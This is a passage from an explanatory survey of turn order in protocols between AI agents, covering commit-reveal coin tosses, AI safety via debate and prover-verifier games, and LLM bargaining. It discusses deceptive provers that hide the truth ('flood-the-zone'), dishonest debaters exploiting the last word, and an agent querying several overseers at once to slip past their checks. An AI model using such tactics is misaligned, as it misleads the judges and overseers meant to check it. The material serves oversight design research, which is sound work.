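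If n = 21 and Alice picks 2, she sends 4, but 5, 16 and 19 would also have given 4. The Jacobi symbol, a label that can be computed quickly, is −1 for 2 and 19, and +1 for 5 and 16. Bob guesses this label instead of even or odd. Even with unlimited computing power, he couldn't tell which of the four numbers Alice picked. To cheat, Alice would need a number with the other label, such as 5. But then 5 − 2 = 3 would give her a factor of 21, so cheating is as hard as factoring n. Blum used a 160-digit n, and assumed that a thousand Cray-1 supercomputers couldn't factor it in five years.

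### Commit, then reveal

The same idea works for any choice, not just a coin toss. Modern versions often use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the text, or find a second text with the same one. A commit–reveal procedure between two agents then goes like this:

1. Each agent writes a text containing its move, its name and a long random string, and sends the hash of that text.
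2. Once both hashes have arrived, each agent sends the text itself.
3. Each agent hashes the text it received and compares the result with the earlier hash.

The agent that sends its hash second gains no advantage, because it learns nothing useful from the first hash. If both agents complete the procedure, it turns a series of visible messages into a simultaneous move. The network defender could use the procedure to reduce the damage from 5 back to 3.3, but the analyst would then have to solve a concurrent game again.

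Leaving out part of the text weakens the commitment. Without the random string, an opponent could hash "heads" and "tails" itself and see which one matches. Without the name, the matcher in matching pennies could copy the opponent's hash and send it back as its own. Once the opponent revealed its text, the matcher would repeat it, so the coins would match every time.

Commitments can also weaken with age. Blum proposed that neither party could take the other to court more than five years after Bob published n, because by then someone might have factored n, and Alice could use the factors to fool a judge. This is hardly a problem for a ten-minute negotiation, but it would be for an auditor checking old logs.

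### Refusing to reveal

A more serious weakness is that one party can learn the result first and then refuse to finish. In Blum's toss, Alice knows who has won as soon as she hears the guess, so she can hang up if she has lost. If Bob then tosses his own coin, she gets the result she wants with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021) gives the bias of Blum's protocol as 1/4.

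An easy remedy in the car example is that whoever hangs up loses the car. Blum had the parties sign their messages so that a judge could force them to finish. In a commit–reveal procedure between AI agents, each agent could put down a deposit larger than anything it could gain by refusing to reveal.

All of these remedies need someone to enforce them and a way to tell a refusal from a broken connection. Moran, Naor and Segev point out in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that an attacker may control the channel and cut the honest party off. Forfeits also don't help if the remaining party still needs a random result, for example to choose which transcripts to audit.

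When the honest party must end up with a coin whatever happens, some bias is unavoidable. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any r-round protocol where two parties always agree on the result if both are honest, one of them can bias the other's coin by at least

$$\frac{1}{8r+2}.$$

It needs to do nothing worse than follow the rules and choose when to quit.

The proof uses each party's backup, which is the result it would announce if the other quit at that moment. Before the parties exchange any messages, their backups are independent, so if each is a fair coin flip, they agree only half the time. By the end they always agree, so at least one message must make them noticeably more likely to agree.

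A cheat who wants heads follows the rules up to that message and then looks at its own backup. If the backup is heads, the cheat sends the message, which makes the other party's backup more likely to be heads too. If the backup is tails, the cheat quits without sending the message. Cleve described 4r + 1 cheats, most of them of this kind, and showed that their average bias is at least the bound above, so at least one of them must reach that bound.

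More rounds reduce the bias, but how quickly depends on the protocol. Cleve also described one in which the parties toss r coins by commitment and take the majority. If one party quits, the other tosses the remaining coins alone. A cheat that quits at the first toss it loses gains about 0.4/√r. Limiting its advantage to one percentage point therefore takes at least about 1,600 tosses, though Cleve's bound does not rule out a protocol that does it in 13 rounds.

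More than twenty years later, Moran and colleagues came within a factor of about two of that bound. Their protocol has a bias of at most 1/(4r − c) for some constant c, so limiting the bias to one percentage point takes about 25 rounds plus a fixed number. It works by hiding which round first reveals the result. An imagined trusted dealer secretly picks that round at random and gives each party one bit per round. Before the secret round, the parties get unrelated random bits. From the secret round onwards, they both get the same bit, the real result. If one party quits, the other announces its bit from the previous round.

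Quitting before the secret round leaves the other party with a random bit that the cheat knows nothing about. Quitting after it is too late, because the other party already has the result. Quitting helps only in the secret round, and the cheat can't tell which round that is. The parties replace the dealer with a cryptographic procedure run at the start. The full protocol refines this scheme to halve the bias.

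In the chicken game, going first is worth 3 points more than going second, so a bias of one percentage point in the coin toss is worth only 0.03 points. That is probably tolerable when the agents are sharing a machine, but may not be when the stakes are much higher. With more than two parties, a completely fair coin is possible if most are honest and everyone can broadcast, but Cleve showed that this guarantee fails once half of them may cheat. Two agents with different owners are always in that position, so a third party they both trust is often the simplest solution.

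### When the model takes turns and the system doesn't

An analyst can impose turns only in the model and let the real system keep moving simultaneously. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong. The team extended PRISM-games, a program that calculates what players in a game can guarantee, to handle simultaneous moves. For several case studies they built both a turn-based and a simultaneous model.

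One of these is about investors in a futures market. Each month an investor decides whether to invest, and the market, playing as an opponent, can bar the investor, but not in the first month or in two consecutive months. With one investor, the two models gave the same answer, because the market has the same information as the investor and can work out when investing is best without seeing the decision.

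The models disagreed when Kwiatkowska and colleagues added a second investor. If both cash in their shares in the same month, both make less profit. In the turn-based model, the investors decide in an order chosen by the market, which then decides whom to bar. Over three months, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 by investing in the first month. In the concurrent model the figure is about 4.33, but getting it requires randomising:

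- In the first month, the investor invests with probability about 0.49.
- In the second, the investor invests for certain if the rival has cashed in. Otherwise the probability is about 0.96 if the shares went up and 0.95 if they went down.
- In the third, the investor invests for certain.

The turn-based model let a hostile rival see the investor's decision and then invest in the same month, which the rival can't reliably do when both decide at the same time. The model therefore understated the guaranteed profit by about 13% and recommended a worse strategy. When the rival was trying to help, the turn-based and simultaneous models agreed.

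An investor who relied on the turn-based model would have been too cautious, but a turn-based model can also make a system look safer than it is. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also studied a network in which three providers share information about whether a user pays for services. In the turn-based model, the user has to finish dealing with one provider, including paying or refusing to pay, before approaching another. In the concurrent model, the user can approach several at once and get more services without paying, because the providers don't have time to warn each other.

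Suppose each of three providers trusts anyone without a record of non-payment. A user who doesn't pay gets one free service by approaching them one at a time, but three by approaching them all at once. A turn-based model of an AI agent asking several overseers for permission could miss the same problem.

In both cases, the turn-based model gave the other side information that it wouldn't have in the real system. In a zero-sum analysis, such a model is therefore likely to err in favour of whichever player sees more than it really would. In the intrusion game, a model in which the attacker always moves first would make the defender look perfect.

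Assumptions about the systems' goals can mislead too, not just assumptions about the order of moves. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also modelled two robots crossing a grid from opposite corners, both moving at once. On a 5 × 5 grid, if one robot tries to stop the other, the other can guarantee only about a 0.91 probability of reaching its goal without a crash. If both only want to reach their goals, each can do so with probability 1.

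Concurrent models take more computing, but the 2020 version of the program could handle some with more than 3 million states in under two hours. Where players had real choices in almost every state, the limit was hundreds of thousands of states for zero-sum questions and tens of thousands for general-sum ones. That is enough for a model about the size of the twelve shared files, so there is little reason to model the agents as taking turns at that scale.

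## Should AI debaters speak in turn?

Debates between language models have too many possible transcripts to solve, so a designer must choose the order of speeches based on theorems about ideal debaters and experiments with real ones. Both support letting a critic read what it is criticising. But in a direct comparison of the two orders, the second speaker usually won more often, and it is not guaranteed to be right more often.

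### A claim that survives every rebuttal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems on debates in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped this would reward honesty, because refuting a lie should be easier than telling one.

In their example, Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant about both places.

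To see how much a judge could learn this way, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and answers yes or no. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" on a question q and each side makes one statement. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=\text{yes}.$$

In words, there is a claim x such that for every rebuttal y, the judge still sides with Alice. The claim comes before the rebuttal in this statement, just as Alice speaks before Bob. Bob chooses y after reading x, so he only needs a good reply to the claim Alice actually made.

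This two-speech debate can settle the questions in the class Σ₂P. That class contains NP, the questions that a single speech can settle without a rebuttal. Each further speech adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate with perfect play and a suitable judge gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

The mathematics is older than AI debate. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) credits Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer with proving in 1981 that games of this kind settle exactly the questions in PSPACE. They can't settle more, because an analyst can work through the possible debates one at a time using only a polynomial amount of memory, enough to hold the current transcript and the results so far along it. The debaters' private reasoning doesn't affect the theorem,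 since a winning reply works whatever the opponent is thinking.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can check a large calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After at most seven splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done a few additions and one primality test. For a range up to a billion, thirty splits would be enough.

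The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any PSPACE question, the number of places the judge must check in the transcript need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. Feigenbaum describes a result from the 1990s in which the judge also tosses coins and needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is. Both results assume ideal players who write their speeches to suit the judge, so they don't show that a person can safely skim a debate in English.

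### When both speak at once

Bob catches Alice every time because he sees her numbers before he points to a half. If he had to point at the same moment as she split the total, he would be guessing. To claim one prime too many, Alice has to pass off one of the 75 non-primes up to 100 as a prime. If she picked it at random, he would catch her only one time in 75, when his guesses happened to lead to that number. If he had to point first, she would put the error in the other half and never be caught.

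For other questions the order doesn't matter. If the judge can always tell which of two destinations is better, Alice and Bob can name theirs simultaneously, and whoever names the best one can't be beaten. Russell and Sundaram (1995), in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP*, defined S₂P, the class of yes-or-no questions that one simultaneous round can settle like this. The debater on the right side has a message that wins whatever the other one sends, and so could show it in advance and still win. *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (2008) points out that the usual definition lets one debater see the other's message.

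S₂P is a fairly small class by the standards of debate. Russell and Sundaram proved that it lies inside Σ₂P and contains every question a polynomial-time algorithm could answer if it could look up the answers to NP problems. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (Ghosh and Watrous, 2020) cites a later proof that an efficient randomised algorithm with the same ability can settle everything in S₂P. Letting the debaters or the judge randomise doesn't change the class. So a debater whose best argument is an objection to something specific, like the passport problem, may not be able to use it in a single simultaneous round.

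More rounds solve this in theory. If the debaters read each other's speeches between rounds, a judge could ignore Bob's speeches in odd rounds and Alice's in even rounds, which would leave an alternating debate. Simultaneous rounds can therefore settle every PSPACE question too, but the debaters may have to write about twice as many speeches.

### Questioning the debaters separately

A judge can also keep the debaters apart, so that each sends messages only to the judge and learns only what the judge passes on. Theorists call this a refereed game. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997, according to Feigenbaum, that refereed games with polynomially many rounds can settle every question in EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be larger, though nobody has proved this.

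So hiding messages gives the judge more power in this setting. Intuitively, a debater that doesn't know what its opponent has told the judge can't fit its own story to it, which is also why police interview suspects separately.

Refereed games can't decide problems outside EXP. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) attributes this result to Koller, Megiddo and others, whose algorithms solve zero-sum games with hidden information in time polynomial in the size of the tree of moves. A debate of polynomial length has an exponentially large tree, so these algorithms take exponential time to solve it.

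The extra power needs several rounds of private exchange. If the judge asks each debater one private question and then reads the answers, the game settles only PSPACE. (Ghosh and Watrous call that game RG(2), because it has two turns, and warn that Feige and Kilian called it RG(1).) Memory also matters. Feigenbaum reports that if the debater arguing for "yes" can't remember its earlier exchanges with the judge, the game settles NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs of exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

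| What the debaters do | Questions that ideal debaters can settle |
|---|---|
| One debater makes a claim and nobody replies | NP |
| Each sends one message at the same time | S₂P |
| Alice makes a claim, then Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| They take turns in the open, for polynomially many speeches | PSPACE |
| Each answers one private question | PSPACE |
| Each exchanges private messages with the judge for polynomially many rounds | EXP |
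| Private messages as above, but the "yes" side forgets earlier rounds | NEXP |

A more powerful protocol is also harder to analyse. A fast algorithm for working out the winner of every refereed game could answer every question in EXP, and theorists have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do that. For open debates with turns, the corresponding problem is in PSPACE, and a fast algorithm is unlikely but not ruled out. Feigenbaum adds that the PSPACE result for open debates is unusually robust. For example, it still holds if random coin tosses replace one debater, while results for hidden messages change with the number of rounds and the players' memory.

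### Who commits first

Order can also apply to the debaters' strategies. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between two neural networks. A weak but trusted verifier is trained to answer a question correctly, and a more powerful prover is trained to make the verifier answer "yes", whether or not that is correct. In one example, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier accepts only if it finds a plus there.

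The prover always speaks before the verifier answers. Anil and colleagues varied which network fixes its strategy first, and whether it does so before or after seeing the question. This gives eight possible orders, with four kinds of result:

| Order | Does best play lead to honest proof? |
|---|---|
| The verifier commits first, before seeing the question (2 orders) | Yes |
| Both commit at once, before seeing the question (1 order) | It can, but the verifier may also ignore the prover |
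| The prover commits first, then the verifier, then they see the question (1 order) | No, because the prover does best by revealing nothing |
| The verifier commits after seeing the question (4 orders) | No, because the verifier can simply fix on the right answer |

The prover stays silent because of how the game scores it. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose half the questions have the answer "yes". If the prover commits to messages that reveal the truth, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of 1 when it is the correct answer and 0 when it isn't, so the prover's average loss is infinite. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 every time, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that nobody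 can tell what is true.

If the verifier commits first, it can require evidence that can be given only for a true claim, and the prover then does best by giving that evidence whenever it can. As in the chicken game, committing first can help because the game is not zero-sum. When the true answer is "yes", both networks do better if the verifier accepts. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a similar result for a game with one helpful and one deceptive prover.

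For someone training a judge, this means choosing the one that does best after the debaters have adapted to it. Anil and colleagues tested their verifiers in roughly this way on two small algorithmic tasks. They froze the verifier, then optimised the prover's messages directly to convince it, and the protocol still worked.

### Probabilities before the attack

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Suppose instead that their power is limited, and Alice claims that a large program is correct and divides the claim into a hundred subclaims, one for each function. One function is faulty, but the fault is too obscure for either debater to find. If Bob has to say which subclaim is false, he has a one in a hundred chance of picking the right one, even if he is sure that there is a fault somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose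 unplanned in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) guarantees that the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check, and avoiding that work is the main way debate saves effort.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debate and change who does what, and when:

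1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim next.

Bob no longer has to find the fault. He can say that each function is correct with probability 0.99. If the faults are independent, the whole program is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which undermines Alice's claim. To defend it, she has to find a number that is clearly wrong, and she can't if she doesn't know where the fault is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does.

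The protocol depends on Bob giving his numbers before Alice chooses a subclaim. If she chose first, he could be careful about that subclaim and give absurdly low numbers to all the others.

Honest provers pay for this protection. Suppose all hundred functions are correct and Alice can prove it. Bob can still give each one 0.99, and whichever she challenges, she can only show that he was wrong by 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the main claim. An argument that needs every one of a hundred steps isn't stable, but one that needs any sixty of a hundred tests to pass is. A prover who relies on an unstable argument will lose on average even when it is right, so the protocol errs towards rejecting claims. (An early version of the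 paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as authors.)

### An advantage that doesn't depend on reading order

Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the only advantage of going second could be seeing more of the opponent's moves. Two programs saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel each to the judge, four or six in total. They had to show each pixel truthfully but could choose misleading ones.

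The judge was an image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. Given random pixels, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four and 59.4% with six. After a debate, the honest player won this often:

| Version | Honest player first | Honest player second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, liar names its digit in advance | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar names its digit in advance | 87.4% | 90.4% |
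| 4 pixels, liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 pixels, liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit | 67.4% | 81.5% |

The judge saw all the pixels at once and didn't know their order, so it couldn't have favoured the last one. The gap between the columns comes from the second player's chance to adapt to earlier moves. It was 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could change its story, but only about 3 when the liar had to name its digit in advance. Making both sides state their answers at the start removed most of the advantage of going second, even though the players still took turns.

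### Experiments with language models

Most early experiments with language models used simultaneous speeches. Two 2024 studies, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, had both debaters write from the transcript of earlier rounds, and swapped the order in which the judge read their speeches. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared simultaneous debates with debates in which the speakers took turns.

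The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They debated 145 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, in three rounds with speeches of about 200 words. In the sequential version, each of the six pairings produced 290 debates. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would win about half of them, and more than 162 wins would be unusual. The second speaker won significantly more than half in every pairing except o3 against Gemini.

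There is another possible explanation, because the first speaker also chose which side to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of a judge to whom Carro and colleagues had given views that conflicted with the model's own. Models often picked the side they expected this judge to like, leaving the other side to the second speaker. But the real judge had instructions to be objective. The same experiments showed that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, so first speakers may often have chosen the side they would argue less persuasively.

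Carro and colleagues say their role swaps rule this out because each model opened at least once. But the model that opened also chose which side to defend. On average, 86% of the judge's verdicts on a given question went to the same side, so it matters a great deal which speaker defended that side. The results are good evidence that the second speaker won more often in this set-up, but weaker evidence that speaking second was the reason.

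The order mattered less for ranking the models. Carro and colleagues gave each one an Elo rating, the system used in chess, after balancing who spoke first. The o3 model came first and Claude second in both formats, but GPT-4o and Gemini swapped places at the bottom. Gemini rated about 35 points higher with turns, enough to raise its chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 55%. These questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show which format leads a judge to the truth more often.

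*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses problems in code, logic and mathematics that have right answers. Its protocol combines turn-taking with simultaneous writing. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why. Both then write rebuttals simultaneously, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. For comparison, the judge sometimes reads only the argument of a consultant, a single model explaining its own solution.

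Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and subject, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points. In the other three, the difference was small enough to be chance. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening. On the logic problems, Elasky and colleagues scored the judges from 0 to 1 on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

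| Judge | Solution only | With the critic's opening | With rebuttals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Rebuttals raised the score in four of the eight combinations and lowered it in the other four, never by more than 0.05. The benefit came from one visible turn, in which the critic responded to a finished solution. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model judged mathematics just as well from the solution alone.

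These judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong. With the stronger pair of Alibaba's Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is natural, because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting a better classifier's answers without scrutiny. The judges always saw the critic's text second, so a preference for whatever came last could also have contributed.

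### Speaking second and being read second

A debater who speaks second can answer the other's latest speech, and may also gain because the judge reads its speech last. The obvious way to separate these two effects is to swap the speeches before the judge reads them, but Carro and colleagues couldn't do this with sequential debates because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

In simultaneous debates, neither debater has seen the other's current speech, so the judge can be shown the speeches in either order, and any difference between the verdicts comes from the judge's bias. An experimenter could measure that bias and compare it with the second speaker's advantage in sequential debates between the same models. If a speech wins 54% of simultaneous debates when the judge reads it second, and the second speaker wins 60% of sequential ones, then roughly 6 points come from having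 seen the other speech. This is only an estimate, because replies read differently from independent speeches and the judge may treat them differently.

Irving and colleagues also suggest checking the judge's opinion after each speech. If, by the end, the judge still swings towards whoever has just spoken, the result depends on when the debate stopped. This can happen with a fixed number of speeches, because someone gets the last word whether or not the argument is finished. The holiday debate avoids this problem because it continues until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind.

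The point of a debate is to let replies expose real errors, so an advantage from answering the other side isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a problem when it helps a dishonest speaker as much as an honest one. Designers should therefore measure how often the judge reaches the right answer, as well as how often the second speaker wins.

### What the remedies can't fix

Over many debates, swapping the reading order stops a biased judge from favouring one debater, but it doesn't make the judge any better. A judge who always believes the last speech will pick a different winner in each order, so every debate ends in a tie.

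Simultaneous speeches treat both debaters alike, though Irving and colleagues warn that the game may be noisier and harder for models to learn. Either debater could also save a misleading claim for the end, because neither one's last speech gets a reply. In a three-round sequential debate, only the second speaker's last speech goes unanswered.

Irving and colleagues also suggest holding two debates so that each agent goes first once, but the judge then has to read twice as much. Or the judge could give the first speaker extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second. That requires a judge who can give meaningful scores instead of just naming a winner, and a reliable estimate of how much of an advantage speaking second gives.

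Two debaters defending rival answers lose little by opening simultaneously, because each can state its case without having read the other's. Simultaneous openings don't suit a critic, which needs a finished solution to criticise. Elasky and colleagues tried having two models each propose a solution, but soon abandoned the idea because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other.

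## Should AI negotiators and traders move in turn?

A negotiator, like a critic, needs something to respond to. Taking turns can give bargaining a single predictable outcome, while simultaneous demands allow almost any outcome. But if there is a deadline, whoever makes the last offer in turn-based bargaining gets most of the gains. The case against turns is stronger in markets with several sellers, because handling offers one at a time rewards speed over price, and setting prices in turn can keep them high.

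### Splitting a dollar

In a game that John Nash studied in the early 1950s, two agents each demand a share of a dollar at the same time. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

If one agent demands 70 cents of a dollar, the other can do no better than demand 30, and vice versa, so 70–30 is an equilibrium. So is any other split that adds up to a dollar, such as 50–50 or 99–1. Both agents demanding the whole dollar is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by asking for less. Nash narrowed the range by making the agents slightly unsure how much there was to split, which favours an even division. Without an addition like this, an analyst can predict very little.

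In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed what happens if the agents take turns. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, with no limit on the number of rounds. A dollar agreed one round later is worth δ dollars now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

Let x be the share that a proposer gets. An agent that refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx now. The current proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps the rest:

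$$x = 1 - \delta x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}.$$

With δ = 0.9 the first proposer gets about 0.53, and with δ = 0.5 about 0.67. The other agent accepts immediately.

This calculation assumes that every proposer gets the same share, but Rubinstein's result holds without that assumption. Let M be the largest share a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, so refusing is worth between δm and δM. The current proposer therefore gets at least 1 − δM and at most 1 − δm. This means the gap M − m is at most δ(M − m), which is possible only if M and m are equal, because δ is less than 1.

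This result requires both turns and agents that don't rely on empty threats. A responder could threaten to refuse anything below 80 cents forever, and a proposer who believed this would offer 80. But if the proposer offers 60, carrying out the threat hurts the responder. Rubinstein's solution, a subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such threats. In the simultaneous game, subgame perfection excludes no equilibria, because neither agent gets a chance to reconsider.

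*Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the formula for agents that differ in patience. The first proposer gets

$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

If an agent with δ = 0.9 proposes first to an agent with δ = 0.5, the more patient agent gets 0.91. If the less patient agent proposes first, the more patient one still gets 0.82. Who proposes first matters less than patience here, and when both agents are very patient, proposing first brings almost no advantage.

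### The last offer before a deadline

Designers usually cap the number of messages, which changes the result a great deal. In the final round, the responder gets nothing by refusing, so the proposer can keep practically everything. The analyst then works backwards, using the same rule as before. With δ = 0.9:

| Offers allowed | First proposer's share | Who makes the last offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | First proposer |
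| 2 | 0.10 | The other agent |
| 3 | 0.91 | First proposer |
| 4 | 0.18 | The other agent |
| 10 | 0.34 | The other agent |
| 11 | 0.69 | First proposer |
| No limit | 0.53 | Nobody |

Changing the cap from ten offers to eleven doubles the first proposer's share. A programmer could easily pick either number without thinking about it.

A random ending avoids this. If the system ends the talks with probability 1/10 after each refusal, the risk of losing the deal has the same effect as δ = 0.9, and the opening proposer gets 0.53. The system can also toss a coin before each offer to decide who makes it. Until the last round, each agent expects half of what remains, so the responder accepts 0.45 and the proposer keeps 0.55. *Project Deal* did something similar when it looped through its agents at random.

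### When each side has a secret limit

All of this assumes that both agents know how much there is to share. Suppose a seller has no costs and a buyer values an item at either 100 or 40 dollars, with equal probability. If the seller can make one final offer, asking 40 always brings in 40 dollars, and asking 100 brings in 50 on average. The seller therefore asks 100, and half the time the two miss a deal that would have helped them both.

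More rounds give the 100-dollar buyer a reason to refuse at first and pose as a 40-dollar buyer. A real 40-dollar buyer may then have to hold out for a while to be believed, so delay becomes rational.

Turns no longer guarantee a single outcome either. The theory specifies how a seller should interpret an offer it expected, but not a surprising one. If the seller treats every surprisingly low offer as a bluff by a 100-dollar buyer, buyers will stick to the expected offer, whatever that is, so many different prices can be outcomes.

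Simultaneous offers have the same problem. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites a 1983 analysis by Chatterjee and Samuelson, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price without knowing the other's limit. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In the best-known equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 dollars above the seller's, so they miss 7 in 16 of the worthwhile deals. The missed deals are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides still capture 84% of the possible gains.

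Making the agents take turns can't improve on that figure. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved, also in 1983, that no protocol can exceed it in this example unless someone subsidises the trade or forces an agent to take part.

Even so, the simple theory matches real bargaining in some ways. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also reports a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million alternating-offer negotiations on eBay. More patient buyers got lower prices, as Rubinstein's model predicts. The model also predicts immediate agreement, but that was clearly not the rule on eBay, where sellers gradually lowered their offers and buyers gradually raised theirs.

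### Protocols for software negotiators

Researchers built negotiating programs long before language models, and most of those programs took turns. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) traces the approach to 1998, when Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described rules that calculate the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behaviour. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later set such programs against each other.

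A simple rule of this kind depends only on time. A buyer might open at 50 dollars and be willing to reach 100 by round ten. If it concedes at an even pace, it adds 5 dollars a round. A tougher buyer could raise its offer in proportion to the fifth power of the time elapsed, which would add only about 1.56 dollars by the halfway point. If two tough agents settle, they will do so at the last moment. These rules are easy to audit because the code determines every offer in advance.

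In each round of the monotonic concession protocol, both agents make a proposal simultaneously. They have a deal if either proposal gives the other agent at least as much as it asked for. If not, each must either stand firm or offer the other more in the next round. If both stand firm in the same round, the talks fail.

In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen introduced a rule that can decide who concedes. Say A wants 80 of 100 dollars and B wants 70. A's proposal would leave B with 20, and B's would leave A with 30. By giving in, A would lose 50 of its 80 dollars, or 5/8, and B would lose 50 of its 70, or 5/7. A would lose the smaller fraction, so A makes the next concession. With repeated small concessions, the two move towards an even split, and neither gains from having made the first offer.

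Two problems remain. When both agents would lose the same fraction and a single concession would be enough for an agreement, each wants the other to concede, which is the game of chicken again. Each agent also has to know how much a proposal is worth to the other, which negotiators usually try to hide.

### When language models open

In theory, opening first gives an agent an advantage because delay hurts the other agent. With language models, who opens may matter for a different reason. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) had models from the GPT and Gemini families haggle over a camera. Final prices were generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and lowest on average when the buyer opened.

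This looks like anchoring, where the first number someone hears pulls later ones towards it. Psychologists have found that first offers have the same effect on people. If anchoring is the cause, making both agents submit their opening prices at the same time would remove the advantage, and they could take turns after that.

A bad opening offer can cost more than speaking second. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small OpenAI models bargained by exchanging only prices. Both sides could accept anything from 225,000 to 235,000 dollars. The buyers opened at 225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The more assertive model sellers opened at only 227,500 to 228,000, giving away at least 70% of the possible gain with their first offer. Human negotiators reliably settled near the midpoint, 230,000. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the effects may not be the same size in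 newer ones.

An experiment that varies only who opens can still mislead if the prompts favour one role. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests every combination of two first proposers, two types of buyer and four patience settings in a supply-chain negotiation. Its agents are given the rules of the game but not the equilibrium. It warns that because each role has its own prompt, the shares the agents win don't measure any built-in bargaining bias.

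### The first offer to arrive

When more than two parties trade, there may be no fixed order, only the order in which messages arrive. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of trade in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Each customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The businesses, which are restaurants and building contractors, also have agents. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the team ran every experiment five times.

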